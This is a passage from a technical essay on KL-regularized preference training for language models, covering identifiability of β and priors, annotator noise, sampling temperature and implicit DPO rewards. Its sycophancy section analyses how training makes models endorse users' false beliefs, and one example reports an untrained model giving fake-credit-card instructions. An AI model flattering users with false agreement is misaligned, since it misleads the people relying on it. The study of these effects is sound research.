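Here δ is the payoff per dollar of wage, V is the variance of the reservation wages, and C is their covariance with the log odds of acceptance at the same wage. When information is nearly free, the second term vanishes, so the largest variance across all descriptions gives δ. The equation then gives β for every other description.

The distribution narrows because workers who cannot easily learn about a task rely more on the wage, which they see without effort. A higher temperature therefore makes them more sensitive to wages. In Wang's application to Amazon Mechanical Turk, the estimated model implies a wage elasticity of 0.287 at current information costs, 0.068 if those costs were halved and 0.037 if they were zero. The average acceptance rate would rise from 2.6% to 8.9% and then 12.9%. An analyst who assumed a fixed prior would tend to attribute strong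 responses to wages to a low temperature, when in this model they result from a high one.

The method needs some job descriptions that let workers learn about the job with almost no effort. Wang estimates that the effort is close to zero when a description states both what the work is and how much there is. The method also assumes that the clarity of a description is unrelated to workers' tastes for the job. That assumption is harder to defend, because employers who write clear descriptions may also offer more pleasant work. The pleasant work would then raise acceptance rates, and the increase would look like an effect of information being easier to get.

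### Reading the prior directly

A developer who trains a language model does not have to infer the prior, because the reference model assigns a probability to any answer. For two answers to the same prompt, the log-odds equation from the 80/20 example becomes

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}=\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

We can compute the left side from the two networks. For each answer, we add up the log probabilities of its tokens under the trained model and subtract the same sum under the reference. If we also know the rewards, we can regress the left side on the reward differences for many pairs of answers. The slope estimates 1/β, and the points should lie on a straight line through the origin. The answers need not come from the trained model, so the regression can include answers the model would almost never produce.

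This resolves an ambiguity from the three-answer example. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.5 gave probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, while a plain logit chooser at temperature 1 gave 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Telling them apart from choices alone would take a large sample. But we know the reference, which was 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and we know that the reward rises by 1 from each answer to the next. For the KL-regularized optimum, the log ratio rises by 2.0 at each step, so the slope is 2 and β is 0.5. For the plain logit chooser, it rises by 1.7 and then by 2.1. These points do not lie on a straight line, so the plain logit chooser cannot be a KL-regularized optimum for this reference.

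Developers also know the β they set, so they know the slope should be 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1. A different slope could have several explanations, depending on which assumption has failed.

One assumption is that the regression uses the same rewards as training, including any rescaling or bonuses. If training multiplied the reward model's scores by an unknown factor, the slope changes by the same factor, and β again can't be separated from the scale of the rewards. Random errors in the measured rewards flatten the line. If their variance is a quarter of the variance of the true reward differences, the estimated slope is 20% too low and the estimated β is 25% too high.

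The reference must also be the model used in the penalty. If developers repeatedly replace the reference with the latest optimum, the effects of the reward accumulate. With a fixed reward and starting from the original model, three rounds at β = 0.3 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. All the pairs combined in the regression must also share the same β, which they may not if developers adjusted it separately for different groups of prompts.

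Finally, the formula describes the optimum, and training may stop before reaching it even if the points fall on a straight line. For example, when magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reward is halfway to the optimum in log probability, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(2\beta)}$, so a half-trained policy at β = 0.1 is identical to a fully trained one at β = 0.2. The regression therefore measures an effective temperature, which developers can compare with the β they set. Real networks are unlikely to progress so evenly on every answer, which would scatter the points around the line.

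### Choices with later consequences

When one choice affects later ones, choices reveal differences in the total value Q(s,a) but not how that value divides between the present and the future. Let γ be the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward a step later. Rearranging the soft Bellman recursion gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{ref}(a|s)}+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

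Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study this equation with a uniform reference and a known temperature. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behavior. They prove that V can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V defines a different reward for which the observed policy is optimal. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. The terms $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, called shaping terms, move reward between time steps without changing which policy is optimal.

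In the earlier token example, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 arrive only when the answer is complete. Suppose a developer instead gave 1.36 for starting with token B, followed by −0.36 for completing answer 2 or 0.64 for completing answer 3. The total rewards and the trained policy would be the same, so an observer could not tell which schedule the developer had used. The observer could still compare complete answers by adding the log ratios of their tokens. The sums are −0.77 for answer 1, 0.23 for answer 2 and 1.23 for answer 3, which are the true rewards minus 0.77. For a language model that writes a single answer, shaping therefore affects only how much credit each token gets.

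The ambiguity is more serious for anyone who wants to predict behavior in a new environment. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. They prove that a policy with a known temperature determines the reward only up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

For example, one driver might get a reward of 1 from a coastal road in any weather, and another might get 2 in sunshine and 0 in rain. If it is sunny half the time and drivers have to choose before they know the weather, the road is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically and no amount of data from that climate can tell them apart. If sunshine then falls to 10% of the time, the road is still worth 1 to the first driver but only 0.2 to the second.

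Economists usually get around the shaping problem by fixing some of the rewards. Kang attributes the classical version of this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and calls the requirement the anchor-action assumption. Suppose we know the reward of one action $a_0$ in every state. The equation above, written for that action, becomes

$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_0|s)}{\pi_{ref}(a_0|s)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

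If we also know γ, β, the reference policy and the transition probabilities, only V is unknown. Each state gives one equation, and together the equations have a unique solution when γ is below 1. Once we have V, the first equation gives the reward of every other action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor could be the payoff from replacing an engine. Any error in the anchor spreads to the other rewards.

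Another solution is to observe agents with the same reward in two settings. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward and temperature but different discount factors or environments, their policies generally determine the reward up to a constant. In the simplest case, one agent has a discount factor of zero, so it ignores the future. Suppose that with β = 1 and a uniform reference, this agent stays in its current state 80% of the time and moves to another state 20% of the time. The immediate reward for staying must then be 1.39 higher than for moving. A second agent, with γ = 0.9, stays only half the time, so the discounted future value of moving must be 1.39 higher than that of staying. Before discounting, the other state's value is therefore higher by 1.39/0.9, or 1.54. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the second agent's relative values for all the states,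 provided that the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. If the two settings are very similar, small errors in the measured policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

A single agent with a deadline can sometimes provide the same information, because its behavior changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that this requires, among other things, that the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps. Text generation can't satisfy this, because texts of different lengths never occur at the same step.

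None of these solutions separates the reward from an unknown prior, because β ln π_ref(a|s) acts as extra reward. If two agents share a prior, comparing them recovers only the sum of the reward and this extra term. As in the 80/20 example, separating them requires either an observed prior or a known change in the rewards.

### Estimating the temperature along with the reward

Cao and colleagues take the temperature as known. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, estimate it from the movements of individuals who may differ in both their rewards and their temperatures. They model each individual's path as coming from one of several possible rewards combined with one of several possible temperatures. To make the problem solvable, they adopt two conventions: the rewards of the available actions average zero in every state, which removes shaping, and every reward function has the same overall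 size, which fixes the scale.

Under these conventions and with a known environment, they prove that sufficiently long paths determine the number of rewards and temperatures, their values, and how common each combination is. For two rewards and two temperatures on a grid of 80 cells, 639 moves per path are enough, though shorter paths may also work. In simulations with only ten moves per path, adding individuals improved the reward estimates but did little to help assign individuals to groups. With 300 paths of 1,000 moves each, a standard selection criterion selected the correct number of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of the runs.

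Zhu, Fang and Zheng then applied the method to 140 autumn migration paths from 79 white storks. The criterion favored four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more often in a group that migrated southwest, and older birds in a group that tended to stay in the north. Among birds with the same estimated reward, those with higher temperatures changed direction more and were farther ahead along the migration route.

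The temperatures depend on the convention that every reward function has the same size. Under this convention, the model describes a bird with weak preferences as having a high temperature, and the data cannot show which description is right. Zhu and colleagues also rely on the convention to prove that a mixture of different rewards at a single temperature cannot reproduce a mixture with several temperatures and the same number of reward-temperature combinations. If rewards could differ in size, it could, because halving a reward has the same effect as doubling the temperature. The model also has a uniform reference, so if a stork keeps flying in a familiar direction out of habit, the estimated reward will include the effect of that habit.

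## Annotator noise, training penalty and sampling temperature

In the stork study, the estimated temperatures depended on a convention about the size of the rewards. Reward models for language models use a similar convention, because the Bradley-Terry model sets the annotators' precision to 1. The learned reward therefore combines how much annotators care about a difference with how reliably they report it. The KL coefficient β then controls how far training moves the policy, and the sampling temperature T controls how randomly the finished model picks each token. Researchers call annotator noise, β and T all "temperature", but changing one is not the same as changing another.

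### How annotators set the scale of the reward

Suppose annotators value answers by a utility u and compare them by the logit rule with precision $\lambda_h$ (h for human). The reward model has to explain their choices with a precision of 1. Given enough data, it learns $r(y)=\lambda_h u(y)$ plus a constant, and the KL-regularized optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{\lambda_h u(y)/\beta}.$$

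In units of the annotators' utility, the penalty is $\beta/\lambda_h$ per nat of divergence. Noisier annotators therefore make the penalty stronger, even if the developer doesn't change $\beta$.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates annotators at different temperatures. Doubling the temperature has the same effect on the labels as halving every difference in utility, so annotators who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so only 75% of the time. The table shows how this changes the optimal policy if the reference policy gives the better of two answers a 1% chance.

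| Annotators pick the better answer | Learned reward difference | Better answer at β = 0.5 | Better answer at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 45% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 8% | 45% |

Halving β exactly offsets the extra noise. Rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, also offsets it if the noise is the same everywhere. If annotators judge travel tips carefully but medical answers almost at random, a single rescaling can't correct both. The policy will stay closer to the reference on medical questions, which may be reasonable, since the labels there contain less information.

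Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent projects replace several judgments of a pair with the majority's choice before training. This discards the annotators' noise, so a pair that split them 60–40 looks the same as one that split them 90–10. If the majority choices are consistent with one another, a Bradley-Terry model can always fit them better by making the reward differences larger. The scale of the reward then depends on when training stops and no longer measures the annotators' precision.

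### Matching the annotators' choices

With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy's odds of giving $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$, the same as the annotators' odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the policy gives A four times as often as B.

At other values of β, the policy's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the answer preferred by the 80% majority 99.9999% of the time. It gives the answer preferred by a 51% majority 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

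Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to this exaggeration. They call a policy preference matching if it gives each answer with probability $e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, and they ask what kind of training would produce one. Suppose training maximizes the average of $r(y)+R(\pi(y))$ for some function R. At the optimum, the derivative of πR(π) must equal −r(y) plus a constant. In a matching policy, r(y) is ln π(y) plus a constant, so

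$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\ln\pi+\text{constant},\qquad R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants do not affect the optimum, because $C_1$ and $C_2/\pi$, averaged over answers, each add the same amount to every policy's score. The remaining term is −ln π, whose average is the entropy. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 is therefore the only regularizer of this form that matches preferences.

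A KL-regularized policy can fail to match annotators' choice probabilities because a β below 1 exaggerates majorities or because a non-uniform reference skews the result. If 60% of annotators prefer A but the reference makes B nine times as likely as A, the optimal policy at β = 1 picks A over B only 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse. Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't prevent it, because the policy is still regularized toward the reference.

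To see how often references are this lopsided, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is part of the reason, since each additional token makes a text less probable.

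If so, the result is little evidence about whether minority views disappear. Any particular long answer is improbable, but there are many more long answers, so a view can be common even if each text expressing it is rare. A policy that matches people's preferences between individual texts can also fail to match their preferences between views. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred an idea with 10 wordings to an idea with 100. A policy that matches preferences for individual texts gives the preferred idea only 13% of the time.

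Another problem with a uniform starting point is that most strings of tokens are nonsense. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and readable text usually scores low. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy bonus, its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. One of the Llama model's answers was just the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

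They therefore kept the entropy bonus only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference, and used the KL penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this reduced the average divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences within a pair of texts from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT. But both models' answers became more than twice as long, and the entropy of their output fell, even though more varied text was much of the reason for wanting them to match the reward model.

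### Whether to copy the noise

Even if people choose by the logit rule, a policy need not choose with the same precision. Pitis draws this distinction, using Luce's axiom to prescribe how an agent should act, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people do act. Whether a policy should match the annotators' precision depends largely on why the annotators disagree.

Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree about 37% of the time in one widely used dataset of conversations, and that much of this is thought to be random error. Two raters would disagree that often if each independently picked the better answer 75.5% of the time. A policy that matched them would give the worse answer about a quarter of the time, whereas the optimal policy with an even reference and β = 0.1 would give it about once in 77,000 answers. The exaggeration is useful here because it removes errors much as a majority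 vote would.

Now suppose that the raters make no errors, but 75.5% of them want one kind of answer and 24.5% want another. An observer who sees one judgment per rater can't tell this case from the previous one. With the same β, the trained policy almost never gives the kind of answer the minority wants.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes the first case. It treats one answer in each pair as certainly better and models disagreement as a fixed rate of flipped labels. Under logit noise, by contrast, mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality grows. With 10% of labels flipped, a reward model would learn a reward difference of 2.20 from any single pair, however much better one answer was.

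A third possibility is that annotators have no preference and answer only because they were asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common for complex, value-laden questions, and that developers should separate these answers from real disagreement before choosing a method for handling diverse views. Otherwise, matching would reproduce guesses as if they were opinions.

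Xiao and colleagues accept part of this reply and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. This limit is sensible, but using one β for all prompts can't implement it, because a low value suits arithmetic while a question about the best way to reduce inequality might need a value near 1.

Slocum and colleagues propose a compromise that splits the KL penalty into two parts. An entropy bonus with coefficient α rewards variety, and a separate penalty with coefficient β discourages text that the reference finds unlikely. The optimum is

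$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the annotators' odds with only a weak influence from the reference. In their experiments, quality began to fall before α reached 1, and they suggest noisy labels as one explanation. More variety helped only on some tasks. On hard grade-school math problems, where the model had 128 attempts, their method beat standard DPO by 10%, but standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems.

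### Sampling at another temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them. If we could apply this to whole answers, the result would be

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi^*(y)^{1/T}\propto\pi_{ref}(y)^{1/T}\,e^{\lambda_h u(y)/(\beta T)}.$$

The three temperatures in this formula, annotator noise, β and T, all change the weight on utility, but only T changes the exponent of the reference. Lowering T therefore strengthens the influence of both the reward and the reference, while lowering β strengthens only the influence of the reward. The table shows the effect of each change on the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

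| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, T = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| β = 1, T = 0.5, whole answers | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| β = 1, T = 0.5, token by token | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| β = 2, T = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| β = 1, T = 2, whole answers | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

As β approaches zero, the policy always gives answer 3, which has the highest reward. As T approaches zero with β = 1, it always gives answer 2, because that answer was already the most likely. A very high β returns the policy to the reference, while a very high T makes all answers equally likely. The two settings are interchangeable only if the reference is uniform, because the policy then depends only on the product βT.

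In practice, software applies T to each token, which gives different probabilities from applying it to whole answers, as with the sharpening methods described earlier. The difference can be large above T = 1. Slocum and colleagues sampled stories from a DPO-trained model at T = 1.4 and got many strings that weren't words. Their method acts like a temperature of α/β on whole answers, and at α/β = 2 its stories were still mostly fluent.

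A developer who wants a different β after training can get close to one by using the reference model as well. The ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so raising it to a power k has the same effect as dividing β by k:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/k}(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right)^{k}.$$

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula one token at a time. For each possible next token, the method adds k times the trained model's logit to (1 − k) times the reference model's logit. Setting k = 0 gives the reference model, k = 1 gives the trained model, and k = 2 approximates training with half the β. In the three-answer example, using k = 2 to move from β = 1 to β = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.26 and 0.65, close to the exact values of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

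Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. At k = 0 it gave instructions, at k = 1 it warned against the idea, and at k = 10 its warning started to lose coherence. The method runs two models, so generation takes twice the time and memory. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining at that value.

### The implicit reward of a trained policy

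The same ratio also turns a policy into a reward model. DPO writes the reward as $\beta\ln[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)] + \beta\ln Z$, and the $\beta\ln Z$ term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. Replacing $\pi^*$ in the remaining term with the policy in training, $\pi$, gives that policy's implicit reward, $\hat r(y)=\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)]$.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a precision of 1, so implicit rewards are on the scale of the annotators' log odds. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, its implicit reward should be ln 4 (about 1.39) higher, whatever the value of β. β determines how far the policy has to move from the reference to produce that difference. At β = 0.5, the odds between the two answers must become 16 times their reference odds, and at β = 0.1, about a million times.

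Scoring answers with a DPO-trained model therefore requires multiplying the log ratio by the β used in training. Leaving out a β of 0.1 would turn a predicted preference of 80% into one of 99.9999%. The scores are comparable only within a prompt, because the missing term β ln Z differs between prompts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the scores are poorly calibrated for answers with a low reference probability and undefined where that probability is zero.

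A higher implicit reward means that training raised an answer's probability by a larger factor, but the model may still be less likely to give that answer. Suppose the worse answer is 100 times as likely as the better one under the reference policy, 80% of annotators prefer the better one, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by 16, so the worse answer is still about six times as likely.

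Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from such cases that DPO and reward-based training share an objective only when the reference is good enough. But the formula for the implicit reward holds for any reference that gives both answers some probability, and their equations show that the KL-regularized optimum also favors the worse answer here. In theory, then, this result comes from the penalty that both methods share, though DPO may not reach that optimum in practice. They propose adding a constraint that pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more likely than the other.

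### Annotators who want different things

The analysis so far describes all annotators with a single utility and a single precision. If annotators differ, a single reward may not fit the group, even if each annotator follows the logit rule exactly.

Suppose half of the annotators value A above B by 3 and B above C by 3, with a precision of 1, and the other half are indifferent. The group prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring A to C are the product of those two odds, so the group should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The actual figure is 75%, because the indifferent half still chooses A only 50% of the time.

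The standard estimate in such cases ranks answers by average win rate. Halpern and colleagues point out that this favors answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike.

Win rates also don't show how much people care. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and every annotator has precision $\lambda_h=10$. Suppose also that 31.6% of annotators value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses a and the second chooses b 73% of the time, so each answer wins half of the comparisons. But the average utility of a is 0.32 and that of b is 0.07. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method can, in general, learn the ranking by average utility without information about which annotator made each choice.

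Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by what they call distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda_h}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda_h}}{1-e^{-\lambda_h}}.$$

This is 1.08 at $\lambda_h=1$ and 5.0 at $\lambda_h=10$, so the guarantee gets worse as annotators become more precise. A noisy annotator's choice frequencies show how strong a preference is, but a very precise annotator picks the favorite almost every time, even when the difference is small. These figures assume unlimited data, and noisier annotators would need to make more comparisons.

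The preference game described earlier attains this bound. If nothing ties the policy to a reference, reward-based training has a distortion between roughly $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_h^2/4$ for large $\lambda_h$.

The exponential losses mentioned earlier arise only with a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues construct such a case from three answers. For example, let $\lambda_h=10$, and suppose nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Answer a wins 0.022% of comparisons against c, while b wins 0.025% because of the small minority who prefer it. If almost all comparisons involve c, the reward model ranks b above a.

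This would not matter if the policy could choose c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the reference almost never gives c and splits its probability evenly between a and b. A limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, then lets the policy put nearly all its probability on a or on b, but not on c. The policy moves to b, whose average utility is 0.0002, even though the average utility of a is 0.1, which is 500 times as high.

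The example depends on annotators spending almost all their time on an answer that the reference almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly reward-based training could do without such a mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answer this for a version that clips the rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. In a representative range of penalty strengths, they find that the distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda_h B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the log ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most proportional to $\lambda_h$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

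The exponential loss therefore results from the mismatch, not from disagreement alone. Developers can avoid the mismatch by asking annotators to compare answers sampled from the reference model. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers is cheaper, but it can make B large.

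## What changing the penalty does to the optimal policy

Economists study a parameter by changing it slightly while holding everything else fixed, then working out how the optimal choice moves. Doing this for β shows how much a weaker penalty increases reward, what else it changes, and what happens when the reward is wrong. The formulas are simplest in terms of the precision λ = 1/β, which rises as the penalty weakens.

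### Reward, divergence and variance

The normalizing constant Z is the reference-weighted sum of $e^{\lambda r(y)}$. Differentiating its logarithm once gives the average reward under the optimal policy, and differentiating again gives the variance of that reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r],\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r).$$

The divergence from the reference is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\ln Z$. When we differentiate it, the two average-reward terms cancel and leave

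$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{ref})=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r).$$

Variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the average reward or the divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) both prove the divergence result this way. The table applies the formulas to the earlier three-answer example.

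| β | λ | Average reward | Variance of reward | Divergence (nats) | Rise in divergence per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.59 | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| Approaching 0 | Infinite | 2.00 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

The variance first rises, because answer 3 starts out rare, and then falls as answer 3 comes to hold most of the probability. A change in λ matters most while the policy still divides its probability among answers with different rewards.

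Dividing the first rate by the second shows that, at the optimum, reward rises with divergence at a rate of 1/λ, or β, per nat. This equals the penalty per nat, and earlier increases in divergence add more reward per nat. At β = 10, the policy gains about 0.05 of reward with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the approximation behind this result. For small λ, the divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of the reward under the reference policy, while the gain in reward is proportional to λ. For larger changes, *BRAT* (2026) integrates the variance over λ to get the total gain in reward.

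### Penalty or budget

A developer can also limit the divergence and train for the best policy within that limit. Because the divergence rises with λ, each limit corresponds to one β. In the example, a limit of 1.06 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. No other policy with that divergence can have a higher reward, because its penalized score at β = 0.5 would then exceed the optimum. Gölz and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their results from one form to the other. Raising the limit has no further effect once it reaches the negative logarithm of the best answers' reference probability, which is 2.30 nats here.

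This equivalence holds separately for each prompt, and the same β gives different budgets on different prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities, but its answers score 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy diverges from the reference by only 0.01 nats on this prompt, compared with 1.06 on the first. To give the second prompt a budget of 1.06 nats as well, we would have to lower its β to 0.05, and the policy would then move as far from the reference as it does on the first prompt for a tenth of the reward.

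A shared β avoids this waste. Because the penalty per nat is the same on every prompt, the policy gets the highest total reward possible for its total divergence. Ziegler and colleagues set their target for the average divergence, so all prompts still shared one β at any given time. The argument assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same on every prompt, which is false if annotators were much noisier on some topics than on others.

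### Side effects on other traits

Changing β also changes traits that nobody meant to reward. Let g(y) be any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length. Its average under the optimal policy is the reference average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by Z, and Z is itself the reference average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the trait's reference average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{ref}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{ref}\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}.$$

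If answer 3 in the example is 400 words long and the other two are 100, the average length rises from 130 words under the reference to 203 at β = 1 and 298 at β = 0.5. For any quantity g, such as length, the rate of change of the average with respect to 1/β is the covariance of g with the reward under the current policy. The variance rule for reward is the case where g is the reward itself.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the covariance formula to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. (They write the precision as β.) Here g is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. With p as the reference probability of agreeing, the change in that probability becomes

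$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the others. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under a strong penalty, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace such a gap back to annotators who favor answers that affirm the user's view.

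Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing always scores 0.5 more than correcting the user. The optimal policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

Under a strong penalty, the effect practically disappears when the reference almost never agrees, as Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) being close to zero. Under a weak penalty, the effect can still be large. If the reference agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises the rate to just 1.6% at β = 1, but to 60% at β = 0.1, because $m_1$ has grown to about 148.

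Changing the penalty can also reverse the direction of the change from the reference. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which flatter the user skilfully, score 2. Agreeing answers score worse on average, so under a strong penalty the optimal policy agrees less often than the reference. If the reference agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 38% of the time at β = 1 and 46% at β = 0.5, but 85% at β = 0.25. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the few highest scores, and below β = 0.46 they make agreement more common than in the reference. A developer who tested only at β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

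As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues find the policy closest to the usual optimum among those that agree no more often than the reference does. For a single prompt where agreement would otherwise rise, this means subtracting $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the first example, the correction is 0.5, which equals the gap. This remedy requires a way to detect agreement with false claims. Raising β does not, but it only slows the drift and gives up useful reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* similarly concludes that controlling the temperature cannot keep probability from moving toward bad answers without information about which answers are bad.

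### Right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the reference is correct with probability s, the optimal policy's odds of being correct are

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 7.4. At β = 0.04, it multiplies them by 72 billion.

| Reference success rate | Success at β = 0.5 | Divergence at β = 0.5 | Success at β = 0.04 | Divergence at β = 0.04 |
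|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 | Over 99.99% | 4.61 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.41 | Over 99.99% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 | Over 99.99% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.06 | Over 99.99% | 0.11 |

The policy moves furthest on problems of medium difficulty when β = 0.5, and on the hardest problems when β = 0.04. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would solve 98.6% of the time a problem that the reference policy solves one time in a billion, though training might never sample a correct answer.

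Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β. To reach 90%, β has to be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, 0.45 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90% of the time. Comparing base models at a fixed β therefore mixes up the strength of the penalty with the quality of the base model. A target success rate is easier to interpret, but the developer has to estimate the reference's success rate first, and a single β still produces different success rates on different problems.

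All correct answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to one another are the same as in the reference policy at every β. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed.

### Whether the objective destroys diversity

In practice, models trained this way often give less varied answers than before training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes this, so even perfect training would have the same result. Their case is strongest when good answers differ slightly in reward. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's is about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

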